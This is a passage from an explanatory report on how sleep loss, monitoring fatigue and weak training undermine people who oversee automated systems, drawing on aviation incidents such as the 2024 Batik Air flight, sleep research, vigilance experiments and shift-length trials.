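# How fatigue and insufficient training weaken human oversight of automated systems

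## What a person overseeing an automated system has to do

Human oversight of an automated system means watching it work, judging whether it is working properly, and correcting or stopping it when it is not. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room operators with chemical plants, clinicians with diagnostic software, and a growing number of office workers with the output of AI models. The system handles almost everything, and the person is there for the rare occasions when it fails. People often miss these failures. Two common explanations are that the overseer was too tired, and that the overseer had never properly learned the task or had lost the skill. Judging either explanation requires knowing what the task involves.

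### Supervisory control

Engineers call overseeing an automated system "supervisory control", by analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general orders, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a US National Research Council workshop, gave the term a strict and a broad meaning. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer "closes the loop" by reading its sensors, acting on the process, then reading the sensors again and correcting its actions. In the broad sense, a computer need only stand between person and process, condensing raw data into a display or expanding a simple command into many small actions. Their simplest example is someone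 who sees a passenger coming and presses a lift's "door open" button, overriding an automatic process.

The US aviation regulator's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), states that the pilot flying is in control of the aeroplane whether the autopilot is on or off, and that the other pilot should always be ready to step in. Some airlines teach a routine called "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene" for entries into the flight computer. The pilot confirms the entry with the other pilot, activates it, watches whether the aircraft does what the crew intended, and steps in if it does not.

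In a refinery, automatic controllers hold flows and temperatures at set values while a console operator watches the screens. According to the trade magazine PTQ (2025), the operator's job is to detect, diagnose and respond to abnormal conditions quickly, preferably before a drifting reading sets off an alarm. Nuclear power stations divide the work more sharply. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, electronic safeguards respond automatically to extreme abnormalities, for instance by injecting coolant, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures.

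*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability, and a radiologist compares these with the images and overrides the software where it is wrong. The paper also mentions a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a particular patient. This second task is the simplest form of reviewing AI output, because the overseer looks for errors in a finished text rather than monitoring a changing display.

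Some overseers follow the machine more closely than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review aggregate results. A radiologist who signs off every AI-written report is in the loop, while a refinery operator is on the loop.

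### The four steps and how researchers measure them

Sheridan and Hennessy list a supervisor's functions as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. Sheridan's short note *Automation* counts diagnosis as a separate function. To handle a failure of the automation, the supervisor has to monitor the system, notice the fault, diagnose it, and intervene in time.

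Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, measured all four in one experiment. Their 49 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system and had to keep oxygen and nitrogen within a safe range. When something broke, a master alarm turned from green to red, and a software aid named the fault and listed the steps for managing it.

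| Step | What the overseer does | Common measures | Measure in Clegg and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Looks at the state of the system before any sign of trouble | Checks made; where the eyes go | Inspections of oxygen and nitrogen per minute |
| Noticing | Registers that something is wrong | Hit rate, false-alarm rate, response time | Time from the alarm to the first diagnosing action |
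| Diagnosing | Works out what has failed | Share of correct diagnoses | Correct repairs as a share of all repairs; diagnostic steps taken, out of five |
| Intervening | Corrects, overrides or stops the system | Time out of limits | Seconds the failing gas spent out of range |

Two rates measure how well an overseer notices faults. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly flags. Both are needed, because an overseer who flagged every case would have a perfect hit rate without separating faulty cases from sound ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI-written reports, of which 50 contain a serious error, and flags 45 of the bad reports and 95 of the good ones. The hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 95 of the 140 flags, about two in three, are mistaken.

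Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. The overseer can miss a fault because the cues were hidden, unnoticed or misread. Cues are harder to read with AI agents, which take many steps on their own. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, someone on the loop needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

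Intervening can mean overwriting a decision, changing an input, or passing the problem to somebody else, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The overseer needs the authority, skill and time to do these things. Clegg and colleagues set a second task in which participants had ten seconds to click on a warning light, and later responses earned no credit.

A person can begin one step of oversight promptly and still fail at a later one, as the life-support experiment shows. The aid first gave correct advice, then gave a wrong diagnosis and wrong instructions on one fault, and was missing on the last fault. Participants began diagnosing about equally fast each time, so response time alone would not have revealed a problem. But 89% of their repairs were right with correct advice, 66% with no advice, and 17% with wrong advice. The failing gas spent about 177 seconds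 out of range with wrong advice, against 85 with correct advice. The experimenters had told participants in training that the aid could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses. Some of the gap between wrong advice and none may reflect the order of events, since the aid went missing only after participants had seen it fail.

### What happens when the steps combine

A made-up example shows why small weaknesses matter. If an overseer succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time, and success at one step does not change the odds at another, the overseer deals with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%, of all faults and lets about a third through. To deal with 90% of faults, the overseer would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each step.

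If monitoring alone falls to 60%, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 44%. Perfect performance on the other three steps would raise it only to 60%.

In practice, the steps depend on one another. Clegg and colleagues note that poor monitoring usually goes with poor detection, and in their experiment it took a conspicuous alarm to break that link. Poor monitoring also makes diagnosis worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who has not been following the process lacks that feel for it when the alarm sounds. If monitoring at 60% lowers diagnosis to 70%, the overall figure is about 34%.

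Dependence between the steps can also raise the share of faults the overseer deals with. If the same faults would defeat the overseer at every step, four steps that each succeed 90% of the time could deal with as many as 90% of faults. If no fault would defeat the overseer at more than one step, the figure is 60%. The 66% figure assumes the steps are independent, and a real control room could fall anywhere between 60% and 90%.

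### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm, and performance suffers as a result.

If complacency requires a missed fault, it cannot explain why the fault was missed. An overseer who never checks a machine that happens not to fail would also not count as complacent. Some researchers therefore compare how often a person checks with an optimal rate. This is the better approach, but it requires working out the optimal rate, which depends on how often the machine fails, how serious a failure would be and what else the person has to do. Checking a very reliable machine only occasionally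 may be rational.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Reliability made no difference to complacency among people who had only the automation to watch.

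Automation bias is a related failing in which the overseer lets an automated aid's advice replace the search for evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is following a wrong recommendation, as when the CT software marks a bleed that is not there and the radiologist reports one. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when the software marks nothing and the radiologist misses a bleed that an unaided reading would have caught. Merritt and colleagues also count failing to act on a correct signal as an omission error. The wrong repairs in the life-support experiment look like commission errors. So does a 2020 result that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

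### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is still the usual starting point for explaining why oversight is hard. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

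People are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Researchers call the decline in detection over a watch the vigilance decrement. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

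Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The owner installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, considering more factors and working faster. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve a decision that it was not good enough to make.

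Taking over from the system is also hard, because it usually happens when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions and more skill than average. But the operator has had little practice, and unused skills fade. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and parts of it are open to challenge. For example, pilots have a partial answer to the "impossible task" in the reasonableness checks that the FAA recommends. They compare a computer's output with a rule of thumb or ballpark figure, which lets them spot an absurd number without repeating the calculation. These checks catch gross errors but miss subtle ones.

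There was also a good reason to leave the remaining tasks to people. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a belief, current in 1984, that for most complex processes a human supervisor handled non-routine circumstances far better than any computer-based optimal controller, partly because nobody could write down the goals and equations for such cases. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability and try to control it with training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of these remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. This doesn't refute Bainbridge, because people may be the best available resource for handling the unexpected and still have to do it in conditions that make poor use of their abilities.

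### Fatigue, competence and the design of the job

An overseer's failure can have its source in the person's present state, in the person's competence, or in the job.

Fatigue is a state that changes over hours or days. It may come from lost sleep, hours of monitoring with little to do, or long periods of demanding work. A pilot who misses a warning at the end of a night flight may catch it easily after a rest.

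Sleep does not make up for a lack of training. A pilot who never learned what a plausible descent calculation looks like will accept an implausible one even when well rested. Aviation was slow to teach monitoring. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, described monitoring failures as a major contributor to accidents and incidents. It added that information to help airlines train pilots in what monitoring the flight path means had only recently become available.

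A rested, well-trained person can still fail at oversight because of how the job is set up. If a radiologist has two minutes to check a report that takes ten, errors will get through. Gaube and colleagues list available time and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors in oversight, and they warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output. In their analysis of a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design and then as one of interfaces.

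These sources overlap, so people dispute whether the "fatigue" or "poor training" named in an accident report was a cause of the accident or a symptom of a badly designed job. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She described pure monitoring as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities the responsibility requires. She also cited a preliminary study from 1979 in which operators reported less stress and better health where the process was controllable and the information about it was coherent. Fast processes, and controls that did not allow frequent actions directly, were associated with more stress and worse health. These were correlations from self-reports, so they don't show which came first.

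## Fatigue from lost sleep and the body clock, and what rest rules achieve

Sleep-related fatigue is the loss of alertness that comes from too little sleep, long hours awake or the body clock's night-time low. Most workplace fatigue rules address it. An overseer can comply with all of them and still fall asleep on duty, because the rules set hours off duty but can't ensure that people sleep during them.

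### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed the standard account in 1982. In his two-process model, alertness depends on a pressure to sleep, which builds while a person is awake, and on a daily rhythm, which runs on however long the person has been up. Daan, Beersma and Borbély put numbers to the model in 1984, using the slow brain waves of sleeping people as their measure of pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pressure after t hours awake is

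S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

where S₀ is the pressure on waking. During sleep, the pressure falls from its bedtime value S_b:

S(t) = S_b × e^(−t/4.2)

The figures 18.2 and 4.2 are time constants, the hours that sleep pressure takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its upper limit during waking or its lower limit during sleep. Sleep therefore removes pressure more than four times as fast as waking builds it.

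Someone who regularly sleeps for 8 hours and stays up for 16 wakes with a sleep pressure of about 0.09. After 16 hours awake, the pressure is 1 − 0.91 × 0.415, or about 0.62. After 20 hours, it is 1 − 0.91 × 0.333, or about 0.70. Most people find the twentieth hour much harder than the sixteenth because the daily rhythm adds to the effect of this modest rise. For a person who got up at 7 a.m., the sixteenth hour ends at 11 p.m. and the twentieth at 3 a.m., when the body clock is close to its low.

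The rhythm also explains why people who have worked all night often feel better at ten in the morning than they did at five. Their sleep pressure has kept rising, but the body clock is now increasing their alertness, which masks some of that pressure.

### What lost sleep does to an overseer

Tired people respond at near-normal speed most of the time, but occasionally respond very late or not at all. Researchers measure this with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person watches a blank display for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a counter appears, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. A rested adult usually responds in about a quarter of a second, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The task isolates the noticing step of oversight, and it needs so little skill that people barely improve with practice.

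Some lapses are microsleeps, episodes of sleep that last a few seconds and that the person may not know they had. An operator who has one responds late to an alarm that keeps sounding, but misses a reading that goes out of range and returns to normal before they wake.

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, and it tends to be worse after deep sleep. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the EU aviation regulator of flying with fewer pilots, cites earlier evidence that it can last up to 35 minutes. The report adds that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may overestimate what they can do.

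Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, randomly assigned 48 healthy adults to eight, six or four hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep. The participants lived in a laboratory and did a vigilance task and short thinking tests every two hours while awake. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, lapses on the vigilance task increased throughout the two weeks. By the end, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two.

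Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then nearly levelled off, and they did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. People felt only slightly sleepy when they were performing worst on the tests. Any rule that asks workers to stand down when they feel unfit relies on them to judge their own fatigue, which people in this experiment did poorly.

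The experiment also exposed a gap in the two-process model, which is a fair guide to the effects of one bad night but a poor guide to those of a month of short sleep. With four hours of sleep a night, the formulas above predict that sleep pressure on waking levels off at 0.30 within about three days, so lapses should level off too. Instead, lapses kept increasing for two weeks. Van Dongen and colleagues found that they tracked the total time spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. If time in bed counts as sleep, that total reaches 30 hours after two weeks at six hours a night and 58 hours after two weeks at four.

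The participants were young and healthy and did very simple tests, whereas an overseer's work is more varied. Wickens, Hutchins, Laux and Sebok (2015), in *The Impact of Sleep Disruption on Complex Cognitive Tasks*, pooled experiments and found that lost sleep also harms complex diagnosis, but less than it harms simple monitoring. The loss in performance is about three times as large during the body clock's night as during its day. One plausible reason monitoring suffers more is that a quiet display holds a tired person's attention less well than a hard problem does.

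This is a problem for oversight because the overseer has to notice a fault before it can interest them. The hypothetical overseer who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the four steps deals with 66% of faults. If tiredness cuts success at monitoring and noticing to 75% each and leaves diagnosis and intervention unchanged, that figure drops to 46%.

### The Batik Air flight of January 2024

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of an Airbus A320 fell asleep over Indonesia with 153 passengers on board. The *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) is unusually useful because it records how each pilot had spent the days before. All times are Jakarta time.

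The crew reported for duty at about 1:30 a.m., flew from Jakarta to Kendari, and began the return flight at about 7 a.m. The captain had got up at 5:30 the previous morning, gone for a run, visited family, and slept from about 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. The first officer had month-old twins and was moving house. He had been in bed from about 7 p.m. to midnight, waking several times to help with the babies. Before the first flight he told the captain he had not rested enough, and he slept for about half an hour on the way to Kendari.

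On the return flight, the aircraft reached its cruising height at 7:37. The captain asked to rest, the first officer agreed, and the captain went to sleep. He woke at 8:22 and offered to swap, but the first officer declined. The captain went back to sleep, leaving the first officer to do both pilots' jobs. The first officer had steered around bad weather by setting the autopilot to hold a heading of 250 degrees. At 8:43 he acknowledged an instruction from air traffic control, and moments later he also fell asleep.

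The autopilot held the heading. At 8:56 a controller asked how long the aircraft needed to stay on it and got no answer. Over the next 15 minutes, controllers called repeatedly and asked other aircraft to try to reach the crew. At 9:11 the captain woke, saw that the aircraft was off its route, and woke the first officer. By then, 28 minutes had passed since the crew's last transmission and the aircraft was around 80 nautical miles off course, according to *A320, en-route, southeast of Karimunjawa Indonesia, 2024*, a summary of the case. The captain told the controllers that there had been a radio problem. The flight landed normally and nobody was hurt.

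The law required at least nine hours of rest between duties, and KNKT gives the captain's rest period as 35 hours and the first officer's as 53. Both pilots also passed a company fitness check that night. A nurse measured their blood pressure and tested them for alcohol, but neither test can detect tiredness. The airline expected pilots to assess themselves with a checklist that included fatigue, but gave them no guidance on how to do so.

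The two-process formulas give the captain a sleep pressure of about 0.63 when he asked to rest at 7:37 in the morning, the level a well-rested person reaches at bedtime after 16 hours awake. They give the first officer only about 0.47 when he fell asleep, even without counting his nap, which is equivalent to ten hours awake after a good night. This calculation counts his five hours in bed as unbroken sleep and leaves out any sleep he had lost in the month since the twins were born, as well as the dullness of watching an autopilot alone.

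KNKT also cites the body clock as a cause. It points to international guidance that night work moves the clock's low point from about 5:20 a.m. to about 8:08 a.m., close to when the first officer fell asleep. A shift that large is doubtful here, because the clock usually moves by about an hour a day and the pilots' previous duties had ended at 12:35 p.m. and 6:42 p.m. Working through the ordinary low before dawn after very little sleep is a sufficient explanation.

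KNKT's investigators concluded that neither pilot had used his rest period properly. That is true of the captain's day but a little harsh, because he normally went to bed at about ten, and the hours just before a person's usual bedtime are among the hardest in which to fall asleep. An afternoon nap would have been better. In its advice to airlines, the Indonesian regulator told pilots to plan their sleep ahead, but KNKT found no such instruction in the airline's manual. It judged that sleeping in flight was most likely a common way of making up for short nights.

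The remaining safeguard was meant to be a cockpit check by cabin crew every 30 minutes, but the procedure did not say how to do it or who should. At 8:29 the first officer called the cabin to ask whether passengers were all right during some turbulence, and the flight attendant counted that call as the check. Nobody looked into the cockpit during the 42 minutes before the captain woke.

### How often pilots fly tired

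The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, ran an online survey from 4 August to 7 September 2026 and had the consultancy Baines Simmons analyse it. The central questions received 7,198 responses, according to EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026). *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reported the most widely repeated result, that 76.8% of respondents had experienced microsleeps on the flight deck in the previous four weeks.

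The blogger Leff (2026), in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, points out that the survey question combined microsleeps with head nodding and having "fought to keep your eyes open". The 76.8% would therefore include a pilot who struggled through one sleepy hour but never dozed, so we cannot tell from the answers how many pilots slept.

The survey has other limits. Pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance about fatigue had more reason to. The sponsor campaigns for stricter rules, and the survey relied on pilots' memory of the busy summer season. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) describes a similar survey three years earlier, in which 75% of pilots reported microsleeps and 12% trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system, against 11.9% in 2026. The close match suggests that the two surveys reached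 similar people, but it does not confirm the results, because both could be skewed in the same way.

The answers about reporting are more informative because they describe how a safety system gets its data. Of the respondents, 24.2% said that when fatigue made them unfit for duty, they usually flew and did not report it. Another 16.8% said they usually called in sick. So 41% usually left their airline with no record of fatigue, compared with 37.2% who usually reported themselves unfit because of it. Over two-thirds had at least slight concerns about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty. A biased sample could inflate all of these figures, but even if the share who left no record were half as large, an airline would have poor data on which rosters exhaust people.

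Headlines often confuse pilots' deliberate naps with involuntary sleep. The German pilots' union Vereinigung Cockpit surveyed more than 900 members, and 93% said they had napped in flight in the past few months, according to The Independent's *Almost all German pilots admit to napping during flights, survey finds* (2025). European rules permit planned naps in the cockpit, so the figure is a poor measure of how many pilots dozed off by accident.

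### Limits on working hours

Duty-time limits are the oldest remedy. Indonesia allows an ordinary two-pilot crew to be on duty for up to 14 hours in any 24, but the Batik Air pilots fell asleep a little over seven hours into their duty period.

Limits on hours work best against fatigue caused by long hours, but much fatigue has other causes. A literature review for EASA, the EU aviation regulator, drew on 21 peer-reviewed articles and ten other reports about long-haul flying. Besides duty length, the most important factors it found included time of day, sleep before the duty, hours awake, workload and individual differences. Leff describes a 2020 field study of 392 aircrew at 24 European airlines, who kept sleep diaries, wore activity monitors and rated their sleepiness. The estimated chance of high fatigue at the start of descent was 15% on daytime duties, 19% after early starts, 31% on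 late finishes and 34% on night duties.

EU rules already partly account for this. For a crew flying one or two legs, the longest ordinary duty is 13 hours after a morning start and 11 hours after a night start. The field study suggests that the shorter limit does not cancel out the effect of the time of day. Captains can also extend a duty in exceptional circumstances, and 38.3% of respondents to the 2026 survey had used this discretion in the previous four weeks. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) complains in *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues key aviation safety concerns* that frequent use of the discretion hides from the authorities how long crews really work.

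Air taxis, air ambulances and single-pilot commercial flights still operate under older EU fatigue rules and some national ones. EASA proposed updated rules for them in February 2026, according to its *Fatigue Risk Management*.

Control rooms have comparable limits. In 2008 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission capped the working hours of nuclear plant operators and some other staff at 16 in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days. The rule also required at least ten hours off between shifts in most cases, and 34 hours off in any nine days. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so these limits may change.

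US refineries follow a voluntary standard from their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. The institute wrote it after the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, where some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The first edition, in 2010, allowed at most seven 12-hour shifts in a row in normal operation and 14 during maintenance shutdowns. Seven 12-hour shifts total 84 hours, more than the nuclear rule allows in a week. The institute revised the standard in 2019.

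Many regulators now want employers to go beyond fixed limits and manage fatigue as they would any other hazard. In a fatigue risk management system, the employer collects data on sleep, rosters and incidents, looks for duties that leave people exhausted, changes them, and checks whether the change helped. This addresses the main weakness of fixed limits, which is that they differ too little between a quiet day and a hard night. But much of the data has to come from the workers. If only about one pilot in eight trusts the reporting system, the airline may be adjusting its rosters with very little data.

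### Shorter shifts for hospital doctors

The strongest experimental evidence on limiting work hours comes from hospital trials that counted medical errors, such as wrong drug doses and missed diagnoses. These trials did not measure how well people oversaw machines, but they did test whether shorter hours make demanding, round-the-clock work safer.

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared two schedules for first-year doctors at a Boston hospital, a traditional one with shifts of 24 hours or more every third night and a new one that limited shifts to about 16 hours. Observers followed the doctors and recorded their mistakes. Doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one. They also made more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors on the traditional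 schedule.

Sixteen years later, many of the same researchers tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units, which switched between the two kinds of schedule in a random order. In contrast to the earlier result, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) reported more serious errors on the shorter shifts, with 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the long ones. After statistical adjustment, the rate was about 50% higher on the shorter shifts.

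The likely reason is workload. Doctors on the shorter shifts looked after 8.8 patients each on average, compared with 6.7 on the long shifts, because the units had not added enough staff to cover the hours they had cut. In the Boston trial, four doctors had shared the work that three had done before. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the difference in errors disappeared. Results also varied by hospital, with errors falling at one, staying about the same at two and rising at three.

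The adjustment for workload is weaker evidence than the trial, because workloads weren't assigned at random. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, where information can get lost. Still, the two trials are consistent with each other if rest helps and overload harms. A control room that shortened its shifts without hiring anyone would recreate the conditions of the 2020 trial, with each operator watching more screens instead of caring for more patients.

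### Planned naps and alertness sensors

Another approach is to manage fatigue on the job, since some people will arrive tired. One example is controlled rest, a planned nap in the pilot's seat while the other pilot flies. European guidance allows up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover from sleep inertia before the pilot takes control again. The other pilot gets a briefing first and stays in frequent contact with the cabin crew, who check at the end that the resting pilot has woken.

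Naps help the person who takes them. In a NASA study of flights across the Pacific, Rosekind and colleagues (1994) gave 12 pilots a planned 40-minute rest and compared them with nine who had none. The resting pilots slept for 26 minutes on average. In the last 90 minutes of flight, brain and eye recordings showed 34 brief signs of sleepiness among the 12 rested pilots and 120 among the other nine, or about three per pilot compared with 13. Leff mentions a 2024 field study in which pilots who had taken controlled rest reacted faster before descent.

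The NASA flights had crews of three, so two people were awake while one slept. In a crew of two, a nap makes one pilot more alert later in the flight but leaves the other pilot alone during it. The Batik Air captain's first sleep lasted 45 minutes, which is the European maximum. He then slept for nearly 50 more minutes, with an exhausted colleague at the controls and nobody checking on either of them. The United States has not authorised controlled rest for two-pilot crews. According to Leff, the FAA wanted more evidence first.

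Sensors could in principle monitor the person who is still awake. The usual method is a camera that measures how often and how long the eyes close. Zon and Roelen question whether this works reliably in changing light and with sunglasses, and conclude that no single instrument can detect every form of impairment. Heart and brain recordings would add information, but Zon and Roelen expect pilots to reject anything worn on the body.

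The system could also look for unusual or missing control inputs. In cruise, however, an alert pilot may make no inputs for a long time, so their absence is weak evidence that the pilot is asleep. Train drivers have to respond to a prompt at intervals, and an aircraft could require the same of its pilots. The prompts would have to be frequent enough to catch a sleeping pilot quickly, without distracting a busy one or becoming something the pilot answers without thinking.

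Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulation in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. They treat this as the standard a sensor would have to meet. A cabin crew check every 15 minutes is far too infrequent to meet it, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

### One pilot awake while the other sleeps

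Aircraft manufacturers have proposed making in-flight sleep a normal part of long flights, so that airlines could operate them with fewer pilots. One pilot would fly the cruise alone for two to two and a half hours while the other slept, and then they might swap. Zon and Roelen examined whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit throughout, apart from the occasional controlled rest. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and assessed one by one the things that can go wrong in cruise. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

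One reason is that a drowsy or incapacitated pilot is hard to detect without a colleague in the next seat. Another is that pilots flying alone have no one to cross-check their decisions. In one of the experiments, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace this kind of check across all the decisions a pilot might face.

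The third difficulty is sleep inertia. When the work becomes too much, the lone pilot is supposed to call the resting pilot, who arrives groggy and does not know what has been happening. Pilots in the experiments found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period after waking, and some thought it unrealistic that a captain would sit and wait during an emergency. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves no time to recover, since a person without oxygen may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask within that time.

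The sleep inertia experiment is one example of why the study could not give a firmer answer. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, planned to test ten crews twice each. They recruited only five and tested each once, which gave too little data for any statistical test. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit of an A320 simulator while the captain flew alone.

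For two crews, the rest period lasted the planned two and a half hours, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended. For the other three crews, an airport closure ended the rest period after 67 minutes, and the fire started three minutes later.

The crews with a newly woken pilot handled the urgent steps about as fast as the others. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute, against 0.9 for the other crews, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, against 1.0. Clearing the fire warning, which is not urgent, took them 6.1 minutes, against 2.3, but much of that gap comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes. In one of the three crews, the woken pilot did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

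This is weak evidence that sleep inertia does no harm. The two woken pilots with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average, and both woke from light sleep. Someone woken from deep sleep during a longer rest could be much more impaired.

The captains who stayed awake may be the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. How much of their fatigue came from being alone is also unclear. They had slept badly, the experimenters did not let them have coffee or food, and no captain flew the same hours with a colleague awake for comparison. They also reported boredom, which can reduce alertness even without sleep loss. One captain felt less sleepy once his colleague was back on duty, and attributed this partly to having company.

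The lack of proof that the practice is equally safe does not show that it is dangerous. The manufacturers did not give Zon and Roelen details of the systems they intend to install, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. The study also left open whether regular sleep in flight might make crews less tired over a month of flying. But because the manufacturers are proposing to remove a safeguard, it is reasonable to expect them to supply the evidence. They would need a system that detects a sleeping pilot within a minute or two. Controllers and other pilots called the Batik Air flight for a quarter of an hour before the captain woke up by himself.

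## Fatigue caused by monitoring itself

In the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had strong reasons to do well, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why, and his experiments showed that prolonged watching was enough to cause the decline. Rest rules cannot prevent this kind of fatigue, because it also affects people who arrive well rested.

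### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white dial, one step a second. About once every two minutes it jumped two steps, which they had to report. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, calls the fall drastic, which is a strong word for 10%, though that is a lot to lose in half an hour on such a simple task.

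Later work confirmed that the loss comes early. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) combined 37 studies and found that for static signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. People lost more when they had to follow a moving signal, such as a clock hand, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the eventual loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. A two-hour limit on watches therefore takes effect long after most of the decline.

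See and colleagues (1995) pooled 42 studies to find out which tasks make people worse at telling signals from the background. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that the average loss across 138 experimental conditions was roughly 0.73 standard deviations. The loss depended on how quickly events came and whether people had to judge each one from memory. For example, people need to remember the usual brightness of a flash to decide whether a new one is brighter than usual, but not to decide which of two lights is brighter.

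When people judged a physical quality such as brightness from memory, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at five events a minute to about 1.0 at 60 a minute. When the events were letters or digits and everything needed to judge them was in view, it rose to about 0.5. In the other two kinds of task, a faster pace did not increase the loss. This suggests that someone who looks quickly through scans, comparing each with a normal one from memory, is at more risk than someone whose screen shows the normal range beside each reading.

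### Seeing less or reporting less

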